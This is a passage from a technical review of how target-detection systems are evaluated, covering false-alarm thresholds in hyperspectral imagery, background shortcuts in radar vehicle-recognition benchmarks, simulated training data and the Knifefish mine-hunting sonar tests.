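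Cañas and Kerekes (2026), in *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection*, used a *t*-distribution for the matched filter's scores in 28,000 modelled scenarios. Detection fell sharply when the degrees of freedom dropped to between three and five. With four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations, an image of a million background pixels would produce about 1,300 false alarms, compared with about one under a normal distribution of the same variance.

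### A blind test with six targets

Researchers need to know where the targets are to compare detectors on real images. Kerekes and Snyder (2010) point out in *Unresolved target detection blind test project overview* that analysts who know the locations can also tune their algorithms to them and report optimistic results. The Rochester Institute of Technology therefore set up a public test, partly funded by the US Air Force, that keeps the locations private.

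*Development of a Web-Based Application to Evaluate Target Finding Algorithms* (Snyder, Kerekes and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. An airborne sensor with pixels about three metres across imaged the small town of Cooke City, Montana, in July 2006. The targets were civilian vehicles and small fabric panels. Entrants get a practice image with the locations of its seven targets, and a second image with six targets, for which they get spectra but no locations. Three of those six are vehicles from the practice image in new places. For each target, entrants upload a score for every pixel. The website counts the pixels that score at least as high as the one at the target's true location, so a perfect result is 1, the target's own pixel.

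In an example from the practice image, a fabric panel had two false alarms. In an image of 200,000 pixels, that would be a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000. However, the website in effect sets the threshold at the target's own score, which an operator in the field does not know. The test therefore measures how well a detector ranks pixels, and an entrant can do well without a way to choose a threshold in advance.

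Six targets are also too few to estimate the detection probability precisely. If a detector found all six and they were a fair sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Withholding the locations doesn't fully prevent tuning either, because the website returns scores quickly and Snyder and colleagues mention no limit on the number of entries.

No detector has consistently performed best in comparisons. In tests reported in *Geometry of statistical target detection* (Basener, Allen and Bretney, 2017), the best algorithms for one class of targets were often mediocre for another, although detectors such as ACE generally outperformed linear ones, especially on targets smaller than a pixel.

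Manolakis, Lockwood and colleagues (2009), in *Is there a best hyperspectral detection algorithm?*, argue that the search for a best algorithm may be futile. They observe that the matched filter and ACE, when properly implemented, compete well with any other detector, even though real data violate all their assumptions. The most important step in implementing them is to keep target-like pixels out of the covariance estimate. Sensor noise, errors in atmospheric correction and differences between the library spectrum and the real target can outweigh any small advantage of a more sophisticated method. They accept that an undiscovered optimal detector may exist, but write that "we may never have sufficient data to prove its superiority".

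Researchers need about 430 independent targets per detector to distinguish one that finds 95% of targets from one that finds 90%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of noticing the difference. Running both detectors on the same targets reduces the number, but it stays above 100. Manolakis, Marden and Shaw had 60 pixels for one of their main targets, 23 of them only partly filled by the target. When detectors differ greatly, a modest number of targets can be enough to expose a bad one.

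### Extrapolating the tail

Background pixels are far more plentiful, but there are still too few to measure very low false-alarm probabilities. A typical image has about 100,000 pixels, which Manolakis and colleagues say lets analysts measure probabilities only down to about one in 10,000. Importance sampling cannot be used to estimate lower ones here because it requires a known distribution to draw from.

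*Extreme value theory* offers a way to estimate probabilities beyond the data. It relies on a theorem from the 1970s: for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level *u* approximately follow one family of curves, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. If *X* is a pixel's score, then

P(*X* > *u* + *y*, given *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape *ξ* measures how heavy the tail is. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), the exponential law of radar noise. A positive *ξ* gives a heavier tail, while a negative *ξ* puts an upper limit on scores. The *t*-distributions of Cañas and Kerekes, with five to three degrees of freedom, have shapes of 0.2 to 0.33.

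The *peaks-over-threshold* method applies the theorem in three steps:

1. Choose a level *u* high enough that only the tail lies above it, but low enough to leave plenty of pixels there.
2. Fit *σ* and *ξ* to the excesses of those pixels.
3. Solve for the threshold that gives the desired false-alarm probability *p*. If *k* of *N* pixels lie above *u*, the threshold is *u* + (*σ*/*ξ*)[(*k*/(*Np*))^*ξ* − 1], or *u* + *σ* ln(*k*/(*Np*)) when the shape is zero.

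Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 pixels lie above *u*, the scale is 1 and the desired false-alarm probability is 10^−7 per pixel. The image would contain 0.1 false alarms on average, too few to find the threshold by counting. The ratio *k*/(*Np*) is 1,000/0.1, or 10,000. With a shape of zero, the threshold lies ln 10,000 = 9.2 above *u*. With a shape of 0.2, it lies 5 × (10,000^0.2 − 1) = 26.5 above *u*. The last column of the table shows the effect of assuming a shape of zero when the true shape is different.

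| True shape | Correct threshold above *u* | False-alarm probability with a threshold 9.2 above *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 1 × 10^−7 |
| 0.1 | 15.1 | 1.5 × 10^−6 |
| 0.2 | 26.5 | 5.4 × 10^−6 |
| 0.3 | 49.5 | 1.2 × 10^−5 |

The fitted shape is uncertain. Even if the 1,000 excesses are independent and follow the formula exactly, a fitted shape of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the threshold has a standard error of about 5. A 95% interval for the threshold is roughly 16 to 37 above *u*. The false-alarm probability is about seven times the target at the lower end of that interval and about a quarter of the target at the upper end.

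In *Physics-Based Detection of Subpixel Targets in Hyperspectral Imagery*, Broadwater (2007) tested the method on six US Army images of about 102,000 pixels each, two of which contained targets. Targets distort the fit because their high scores end up in the tail, so Broadwater's program calculates a band that should contain 90% of the fitted values. If more than 10% of the actual values lie outside the band, the program discards the highest scores and fits the tail again.

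At a desired false-alarm probability of 10^−5, an ideal threshold would produce about one false alarm per image, or six in total. For the ACE detector, thresholds from Gaussian theory produced 94 and the extreme-value thresholds produced 13. Broadwater also tried ranking the pixels and setting the threshold at the matching position in the list. That worked perfectly in the four images without targets. In the other two, the targets took up the top of the list, so the detector found only 2% and 3% of them, compared with 98% and 100% using the extreme-value thresholds.

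This is good evidence that fitting the tail beats the Gaussian calculation, but much weaker evidence about very low probabilities, since the comparison at 10^−5 depends on a few pixels. Broadwater also simulated 1,000 values from a Gaussian and extrapolated to a probability of 10^−4, ten times beyond the data, as in the worked example. The average threshold was 3.52 standard deviations instead of the correct 3.72, which gives a false-alarm probability about twice the intended 10^−4. Discarding high scores is also risky, because if they came from an unusual roof and not from a target, the new threshold will be too low for the next image with such a roof.

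### Correlated pixels and changing scenes

The uncertainty above assumes that pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels often show the same roof or road. If the 1,000 high scores came in clumps of ten near-identical pixels, they would carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error of the threshold would rise from about 5 to about 17, nearly as large as the difference between 9.2 and 26.5. Statisticians often keep only the highest value from each clump to deal with this. The result is a rate of false clumps, which is closer to what an analyst has to check.

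The tail also changes from scene to scene. *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) describes the same problem in photographs of railway track, where changes in lighting and viewpoint make the false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold vary widely. Its solution builds on Broadwater and Chellappa's method of adapting the threshold to new data. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) refits the tail in each time window, using the top 2% of scores and at least 30 excesses. It limits changes in the threshold to 5% per window and describes its target probability as "not a guaranteed false-positive rate".

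Images can similarly be divided into regions that are fitted separately, but each fit then has less data. The blocks in the HYDICE image each had 25,000 pixels, so the top 0.1% of a block is only 25 pixels. The background model is also harder to estimate from less data, because a mean and covariance matrix for 144 bands contain 10,584 separate numbers. *Is there a best hyperspectral detection algorithm?* recommends estimating one covariance matrix from the whole image for this reason. An analyst could still use that matrix to compute the scores and fit separate tails to different types of ground.

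None of these remedies confirms the extrapolation. Confirming it requires a larger set of independent background images. Even new work often omits this check. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which applies peaks-over-threshold to data streams, tests its thresholds at probabilities of 10^−2 and 10^−3 but not at probabilities below one over the number of samples, where simple counting fails.

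### Measuring performance at low false-alarm rates

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random target pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on drone images of inert PFM-1s, which are small plastic mines. Over the full area of 5.9 million pixels, the matched filter had an AUC of 0.994. The remaining 0.006 means that, on average, about 35,000 background pixels outscored a mine pixel. Average precision, which summarises the share of correct reports across all thresholds, was only 0.043.

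On a smaller test area, three detectors had almost the same AUC but differed widely in precision:

| Detector | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filter | 0.982 | 0.358 |
| ACE | 0.989 | 0.691 |
| Small neural network | 0.982 | 0.814 |

The network had the best average precision, but it did not consistently beat ACE at the lowest false-alarm rates. The test area contained only two mines, so one more could easily change the ranking.

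*Improved Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection via Unsupervised Subspace Modeling* (2025) reports the area under the ROC curve only for false-alarm probabilities up to 1%. This partial area is more relevant than the full area, although a false-alarm probability of 1% is still far too high when targets are rare. The paper's method beat its competitors on this measure for four of five datasets, but not for Forest.

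Cañas and Kerekes plotted the false-alarm probability on a logarithmic scale before measuring the area under the ROC curve (AUC), so that the step from 10^−5 to 10^−4 counts as much as the step from 10^−1 to 1. For three example detectors, the ordinary AUC ranged from 0.9 to 1.0, while the logarithmic version ranged from 0.27 to 0.90. Using the logarithmic version, they found that haze that cut visibility to between two and six kilometres limited detection most in their modelled scenes, followed by targets that filled only 15% to 35% of a pixel, and then by heavy-tailed clutter.

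Average precision depends on the scene as well as the detector. When Lekhak and colleagues cropped their image to the region around the PFM-1 mines, the average precision of the same matched filter rose from 0.043 to 0.523. Many of the false alarms outside that region came from ground markers used to align the images. The markers' spectra do not resemble a mine's, and Lekhak and colleagues have not yet explained why the markers scored high. A threshold fitted to the cropped region would probably have been too low for the full image.

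## Synthetic aperture radar: high benchmark scores that came from the background

An unusual background mostly causes false alarms in hyperspectral images, but in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images the background has also made recognition software look better than it is. Researchers have compared this software on one public set of vehicle images since the 1990s, and modern neural networks classify about 99% of its test images correctly. A network given only the ground around the vehicles can still classify 73% of them correctly.

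### Three stages and a benchmark for the last one

*Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, by Novak, Owirka and Netishen, describes Lincoln Laboratory's test of its three-stage design on 339 targets and five square kilometres of clutter. The first stage, the prescreener, uses a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector to find bright returns. Novak and colleagues ran it on pixels one metre across instead of one foot, which left about one-eleventh as many pixels to check. They had to set its threshold low to catch most of the targets, so it produced many false alarms for the later stages to reduce.

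After the discriminator removes natural clutter, the classifier rejects man-made objects that aren't targets and names the rest. *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Verbout, 1993) states the underlying assumption that every input belongs to exactly one category from a fixed list, such as tank, truck or gun. An unfamiliar type of vehicle violates that assumption.

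Most research since then has focused on the classifier, largely because of the *Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition* (MSTAR) dataset. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. It contains airborne radar images, at 0.3-metre resolution, of ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is a small crop, called a chip, with one vehicle at its centre, so a score on the dataset does not measure how often a system misses vehicles or raises false alarms on empty ground.

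Under MSTAR's *standard operating condition*, developers train on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and test on 3,203 chips taken at 15°. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points. The *extended operating conditions* involve larger changes, such as depression angles of up to 45°, different equipment on the vehicles, turned turrets or partly hidden targets. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have devised more than 50 test configurations from the dataset.

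The standard condition is an easy test because the two angles are only 2° apart, most of the public images come from the same location, and eight of the ten types appear in only one variant. Liu and colleagues consider the benchmark saturated, though they estimate that more than half of the studies in the field still use it. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), however, describes it as challenging.

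### How the flaw came to light

The first warnings came in 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues found that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. They cautioned against expecting similar results in real conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle* (Shaya, 2026) recounts this history and later experiments. In 2018, for example, another team trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, and it classified over 40% of the chips correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

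*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that the clutter reveals the vehicle type because the radar often imaged all examples of one type against the same background. The whole site was flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar. If one vehicle stood on slightly wetter grass, its training and test chips would both show that grass.

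Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, measured how much a network depends on this. They trained it on ordinary MSTAR chips, then blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the clutter in the test chips. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle, and to 33% without the clutter. The results varied enormously between vehicles:

| Vehicle | Whole chip | Vehicle blacked out | Clutter blacked out |
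|---|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 armoured vehicle | 99% | 88% | 9% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 97% | 97% | 34% |
| BTR-70 personnel carrier | 100% | 29% | 5% |
| T-72 tank | 97% | 0% | 17% |
| ZSU-23-4 air-defence vehicle | 99% | 4% | 99% |
| All ten types | 98% | 27% | 33% |

The network identified both the ZSU-23-4 and the BRDM-2 with 99% accuracy on whole chips, but it recognised the ZSU-23-4 from the vehicle and the BRDM-2 largely from its surroundings. Shortcuts may not explain all of this pattern. Radar waves that bounce between vehicle and ground leave traces outside the vehicle's outline, and Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may answer "ZIL" when it is unsure. The network was also not trained on images with blacked-out areas, which could lower its accuracy whatever those areas covered.

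Hiding one region at a time also gives a poor idea of each region's share, because the regions work together. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages the effect of adding a region over every order in which the regions could be added. If *v* is the score with only the named regions visible, the clutter's share is

⅓[*v*(all) − *v*(vehicle, shadow)] + ⅙[*v*(clutter, vehicle) − *v*(vehicle)] + ⅙[*v*(clutter, shadow) − *v*(shadow)] + ⅓[*v*(clutter) − *v*(nothing)]

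With the accuracies that Belloni and colleagues measured, and 10% for an empty image, clutter's contribution is ⅓(98 − 33) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(23 − 10), or 33 percentage points. The same calculation gives the vehicle 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5, so clutter accounts for about 38% of the network's gain over guessing.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the internal scores of eight networks. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the highest share also had the best test accuracy, 98.2%, so choosing by MSTAR score would have selected the network that relied most on the background. Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness, which differs between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test sets. When they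 evened out this ratio, the networks used the clutter less, but large ones could still use its texture.

Peng and colleagues avoided black holes by replacing the background with real clutter that the same radar had recorded elsewhere. The accuracy of six networks fell from 96–98% to 23–50%. Just doubling the power of the original clutter lowered their accuracy by 35 to 73 percentage points.

They also propose a training method that makes networks rely less on the background. During training, the network is given each vehicle both on its original background and on a blank or random one, with a penalty if its internal representations of the two differ. Afterward, swapping in real clutter lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, and accuracy on ordinary chips fell by no more than 1.3 points. Doubling the clutter's power still lowered some networks' accuracy by about 20 points. The method needs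 an outline of the vehicle and its shadow for every training image. Pasting a vehicle onto new ground also leaves out the radar waves that would have bounced between the two, so these results may not fully carry over to vehicles that are actually on unfamiliar ground.

### A newer dataset with the same shortcut

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. A drone-borne radar imaged 40 types of vehicle in five scenes (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil), at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. All 40 types are civilian: cars, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles. Results may not carry over to tanks, which have different shapes and rotating turrets. Liu and colleagues report 194,324 images, but this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya used 97,375.

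To test whether the background shortcut had survived in the new dataset, Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image network that had already learned from ordinary photographs, separately on four kinds of input:

- the whole chip
- the background only, with a square over the vehicle set to zero
- the target only, with everything outside such a square set to zero
- the mask position only, a black-and-white map of where the square lies

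The last input tests whether the position of the hole reveals the type of vehicle. To avoid giving other clues, the square is the same size for every type, and the software adjusts contrast using only the visible pixels. Shaya repeated each training run from three random starting points, called seeds, and averaged the results. The scores typically differed by about a point between seeds. This shows that they do not depend on a lucky run, but not that they would be similar for other vehicles or places.

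| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | not tested (vehicles centred) | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background figure, Shaya removed the central 96 × 96 pixels of a 128 × 128 chip, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. Removing only the central 64 × 64 pixels gave almost the same result, 74.9%, so the clues must extend well away from the vehicle. A small network without pretraining reached 61.8% from the frame alone.

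Unlike Belloni and colleagues, Shaya trained the networks on masked images, so the masks were not new to them at test time. The experiment therefore measures how much the background reveals about the vehicle's type, not how much a network trained on whole chips uses it. The 98.5% score for the target alone shows that a network can classify MSTAR vehicles accurately without the background, but the 99.1% score on whole chips does not show whether a network trained on them uses it.

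ATRNet-STAR has several backgrounds, which should have weakened the shortcut, but its standard test splits the chips at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Chips of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random split often puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. The radar also recorded each view in four polarisations (different orientations of the transmitted and received waves). If each chip has a 30% chance of going into the test set, the probability that the other three polarisations of a test chip's view are all there too is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of test chips therefore have at least one counterpart in the training set showing the same vehicle on the same spot from the same direction.

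A network can do well on such a test by remembering places. Shaya declined to make new random splits for this reason, but used the official one as it stands, so both the 90.8% and the 63.3% probably benefit from it. Splitting by scene, flight or individual vehicle instead keeps near-duplicates together. (The next section describes a field test of a mine-hunting sonar with a similar flaw.)

The official scene-change test splits the data by scene, so developers train on sandstone and bare soil and test on the city, factory and woodland. On whole chips, accuracy falls from 96.8% on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8% on the new scenes. Hiding the background raises accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, with gains in all three, so the background that helped the network before now causes errors.

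Background is only part of the problem, since accuracy falls from 94.7% to 30.8% even with the target alone. Liu and colleagues explain that buildings and roadside trees can also put a vehicle in radar shadow, and that returns from nearby trees can land on top of it in the image. The "target only" test also leaves in some background. Its square is 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45, so roughly two-thirds of a typical square is background.

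Training on more radar data did not solve this. SARATR-X is a *foundation model*, a network trained on a large general collection before being adapted to particular tasks. It learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. On whole chips it matched ConvNeXt, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% and 67.5%, higher than ConvNeXt. Learning to fill in terrain may have made it good at telling one patch of ground from another, though Shaya has not tested this explanation.

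On new scenes SARATR-X reached only 16.8%, or 26.1% with the target alone. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. Which network does better evidently depends on details of the training, but both fail on new scenes regardless.

### Missing angles and partly filled libraries

Recognition systems in the field compare sensor images with a library of reference images, and no library covers every vehicle from every angle. To test how a missing angle affects recognition, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four depression angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the remaining angles. Each network was trained on a total of 230 chips per vehicle type, however many angles were included.

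Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. These averages cover a wide range, as the results for training at a single angle show:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

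A network trained at 45° scores 71.9% at 30° but 41.6% at 60°, although both angles are 15° from the training angle. This may be because shadows and the strongest reflecting surfaces change fastest when the radar looks steeply down, but Shaya has not tested this explanation either. A library planned around the average gap would cover steep angles worst.

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. With a 15° gap between training and test angles, the average score was 57.9% with one training angle and 56.3% with three. Adding more images from one angle helps only at nearby angles. Liu and colleagues trained a similar network on 24,361 chips taken at 15°, over twice as many as Shaya used. It scored higher than Shaya's network at 30°, with 63.2%, but no better at 60°, with 21.3% compared with Shaya's 22.4%.

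Filling the gaps in a library for most vehicle types can make the remaining types harder to recognise. Shaya gave the network images of all 40 types at 15°, but images at 60° for only 30 of them, and then tested it at 60°. Accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at 60°. At a gap of 30°, the same comparison showed a drop from 41.0% to 28.7%, and at a gap of 15° the effect was small.

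The network apparently learned that an image that looks like 60° must show one of the 30 types it had seen at 60°. It gave one of those 30 names to 89.5% of the chips of missing vehicles. Shaya calls such errors confident, but the experiment counts only the network's first choice and does not measure its confidence. (The section on aerial imagery covers what confidence scores do with unfamiliar inputs.)

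The collection angle is always known, so Shaya proposes checking it against the library entries for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check needs no change to the network, but it would not detect an unfamiliar background or a vehicle missing from the library.

An overall score would not reveal the problem with the missing types. The network was right 68.6% of the time on the 30 types it had seen at 60°. If all 40 types are equally common in the test, partly filling the library raises overall accuracy at 60° from 22% to about 54%, even though accuracy on the 10 missing types falls by more than half.

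Uneven test sets add to this. Only 4,047 of the 77,791 images in the scene-change test show woodland. The ConvNeXt that Liu and colleagues trained scored 16.5% on the whole test and 4.2% in woodland. Getting every woodland image wrong would have lowered its total by only 0.2 points, even though an enemy who learned of the weakness could park all its vehicles among trees.

### Training on simulated images

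Developers can't feasibly measure every vehicle at every angle, on every kind of ground, with its turret in every position, so they have turned to simulation. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) report progress with their simulator, Salsa. It sends virtual rays at a 3D model of a vehicle and the ground beneath it, follows them as they bounce, and computes the returning waves. The French defence ministry funded the work.

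Camus and colleagues simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles using 3D models available on the internet. They simulated each vehicle at three depression angles and every half degree of rotation, producing 21,600 images in less than ten minutes on one graphics card. During training, the software randomly varied the clutter, noise, resolution and vehicle position in each image. The resulting networks correctly classified 86% of the real MSTAR test images, although their training included no real radar images of the vehicles. Accuracy rose to 87% when the researchers also varied the simulated ground and averaged the outputs of five networks.

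This 87% cannot fairly be compared with the 99% of networks trained on real images. Every simulated training image had random clutter, so a network could not learn which vehicle stood on which patch of grass, and its accuracy has to come from the vehicle and its immediate effects on the ground. Camus and colleagues compared some simulator settings by their accuracy on the MSTAR test images, which makes their best results slightly optimistic.

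It is still a large advance. In 2025 another French team reached almost 71% on MSTAR from simulated images alone. Higher scores had come from easier tests. SAMPLE is a public set of paired simulated and real images, made to help researchers close the gap between the two. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* acknowledges that early research had not conclusively closed that gap. Networks trained on SAMPLE's simulated images have since reached almost 95% on its real ones. However, the set covers only 70° of the 360° around each vehicle, and its makers took great care to match the 3D models to the actual vehicles. Camus and colleagues found in earlier work that the score fell to 66% under slightly less favourable conditions.

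Accuracy on real images depended a good deal on how the ground was simulated. Leaving out the waves that bounce between vehicle and ground reduced accuracy to 78%, and simulating perfectly flat ground gave 79%. Rough surfaces gave between 82% and 86%, depending on the kind of roughness. Any single simulated surface may not match the ground where a vehicle is found, so Camus and colleagues trained on nine surfaces at once.

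Their simulations still leave out much of what varies in the field. Turrets do not turn, fuel tanks are not added or removed, and there are no trees or bushes nearby, though the team plans to add all of these variations. Salsa also saves time by calculating each image from a single point on the aircraft's path, so it misses changes in the echo as the aircraft moves. Hidden vehicles are particularly hard to simulate. Researchers usually set part of an image to zero, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, looks quite different from a vehicle behind a real obstacle.

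Simulated images are also a doubtful substitute for real ones in testing. Camus and colleagues made a simulated copy of the MSTAR test set and distorted it to mimic the difference between simulation and reality. Their networks averaged 93.6% accuracy on this set and about 87% on the real images, so the error rate on the simulated set was about half the true one. A few hundred real images are enough to reveal this discrepancy because an error rate of 13% is high. If an error occurred once in 100,000 images, nobody would have enough real images to check the simulated estimate.

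## Sonar: a mine-hunting system tested where it was trained

Networks that recognise vehicles in radar images can lose most of their accuracy when the scene changes, and sonar software that recognises mines has a similar weakness. In May 2019 the US Navy tested Knifefish, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that hunts for mines, in conditions much like those its developers had used to train its software. The Pentagon's testers could not say how well it would work in other conditions.

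### From echoes to mine-like contacts

Many mine-hunting vehicles carry *side-scan sonar*. The vehicle travels in a straight line a few metres above the seabed and sends short pulses of sound out to both sides. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in water, so an echo from 75 metres away returns after a tenth of a second. Each pulse adds one row to an image, showing the strength of the returning sound over time. An object standing on the seabed gives a bright echo and blocks sound from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark shadow. From a vehicle ten metres up, an object half a metre tall casts a shadow 2.6 metres long at a distance of 50 metres, and 5.3 metres long at 100. The shadow's outline is often a better clue to the object's shape than the echo.

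Shadows also hide mines. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024) found in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* that detection gets harder towards the edge of the image, where shadows cover more of the seabed. The sonar also gives a poor image of the strip directly beneath the vehicle, so the vehicle has to cover that strip from a neighbouring track. Synthetic aperture sonar produces sharper images by combining echoes from many points along the track, as SAR does with radio waves. Low-frequency sound can pass into mud and sand and reveal buried mines.

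Navies divide the work that follows into detection, classification and identification. Detection picks out objects, and classification separates those that look like mines from rocks, fish traps and debris. The objects that look like mines are called *mine-like contacts*. A diver or a second vehicle then identifies each one up close.

*Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) automated this whole chain in exercises off Portugal. One vehicle, MUSCLE, surveyed the seabed with synthetic aperture sonar and used onboard neural networks to label each object as a mine or not a mine. Another vehicle, BIONDo, inspected the contacts with an acoustic camera with a range of at most 15 metres.

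CMRE also tried a network design that detects and classifies in one step. It found 56% of the targets, compared with 28% for the older detector. The paper does not give false-alarm rates for this comparison, so part of the gain may come from a more permissive threshold. The new design combines eight networks and was too slow to run on board in real time, so the team ran it separately from the mission.

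Another set of networks estimated the quality of each image. Discarding contacts from poor images removed about 20% of the false alarms and only slightly reduced the share of mines classified correctly. But a navy worried about missed mines has reason to search the spot again when an image is poor, rather than discard the contact.

### The risk that mines remain

A captain cannot tell whether a channel is safe just from a list of the mines found, so navies also estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that mines remain after the search. They start from the chance that the system will detect and correctly classify a mine at a distance *y* to the side of the vehicle's track. The *P(y) curve* plots this chance against distance. The chance is low beneath the vehicle, higher farther out, and lower again at long range.

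Traditional planning tools treat the search area as a uniform channel and calculate a single cross-section. The CMRE planner instead works on a two-dimensional grid and maps the expected performance at each point. If the navy removes or destroys every mine it finds, the average chance of finding a mine across the area is the *clearance*.

Suppose five mines lie at random in an area that is four-fifths sand and one-fifth rock, and one pass finds 95% of mines on sand and 50% of mines on rock. The clearance is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. The chance of finding all five mines is 0.86^5, or 47%, so the chance of missing at least one is 53%.

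| Search | Clearance | Average number of mines left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 86% | 0.70 | 53% |
| One pass, then a second over the rock | 91% | 0.45 | 38% |
| Two passes everywhere | 94.8% | 0.26 | 23% |
| One pass that finds only 70% on sand | 66% | 1.70 | 87% |

After one pass, an average of 0.7 mines remain, 0.5 of them on the rock, although rock covers only a fifth of the area. A map of the risk therefore helps a commander more than one overall figure. The last row shows the case where the software performs worse on this sand than it did in tests. The navy would still report a risk of 53%, because it would be using the old curve.

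The figures in the second and third rows hold only if the two passes are independent. If the classifier misses a mine because nothing similar appeared in its training data, it will probably miss the mine again on the next pass.

In practice, searchers don't know how many mines there are. If intelligence officers put the chance that an area contains a single mine at 50%, and a search with 86% clearance finds nothing, the chance falls to 12%. If the true clearance is 66%, it falls only to 25%.

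### Twelve missions near Boston

General Dynamics built Knifefish to find mines that float on a mooring, lie on the seabed or are buried in it. The vehicle records sonar data during its mission, and machine-learning software on the host ship analyses the data after the crew recovers the vehicle. In November 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general urged the Navy to reassess or even cancel the programme, according to Defense Daily's *Navy's Knifefish UUV Draws Inspector General Criticism*.

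The May 2019 trial was an *operational assessment*, an early look at a system before its full operational test. The public account of it is *Knifefish UUV*, from the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. Trained Navy operators completed 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbor, six in each of two areas. The targets were dummy mines that the Navy's test force had accredited as stand-ins for foreign ones. On two missions, the operators launched an extra vehicle in neighbouring water without targets, to check that vehicles working at the same time would not interfere with each other.

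DOT&E concluded that Knifefish needed further development. It considered the testing adequate for its stated objectives, but listed several things that the test could not show:

- The areas and conditions resembled those in which the developers had trained and tuned the classification software, so DOT&E was "unable to assess" performance in places new to the system.
- The targets represented only a few types of mine, and the developers had used the same types.
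- The test produced no data on whether the system could tell mines from harmless objects that look like them.
- DOT&E could not fully assess how performance on buried mines varied with depth of burial.

General Dynamics had already evaluated Knifefish off Boston two years earlier, again with Navy test targets, according to Marine Technology News' *US Navy Tests UUV for Mine-hunting Operations* (2017). A test under familiar conditions shows whether the system works at all and can reveal serious faults cheaply, but it has the same flaw as a radar benchmark whose training and test images share a background.

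The missing data on harmless objects matter just as much in practice. Suppose an area contains ten mines and 1,000 mine-like rocks, and the software finds nine of the mines. If it also reports 1% of the rocks as mines, divers have 19 contacts to inspect; at 30%, they have 309. Inspecting 19 could take days, while inspecting 309 might take so long that the navy abandoned the search.

Even a perfect record would have left a lot of uncertainty. For as few as 12 trials the rule of three is slightly rough, so it is better to solve the original equation exactly:

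(1 − *p*)^12 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

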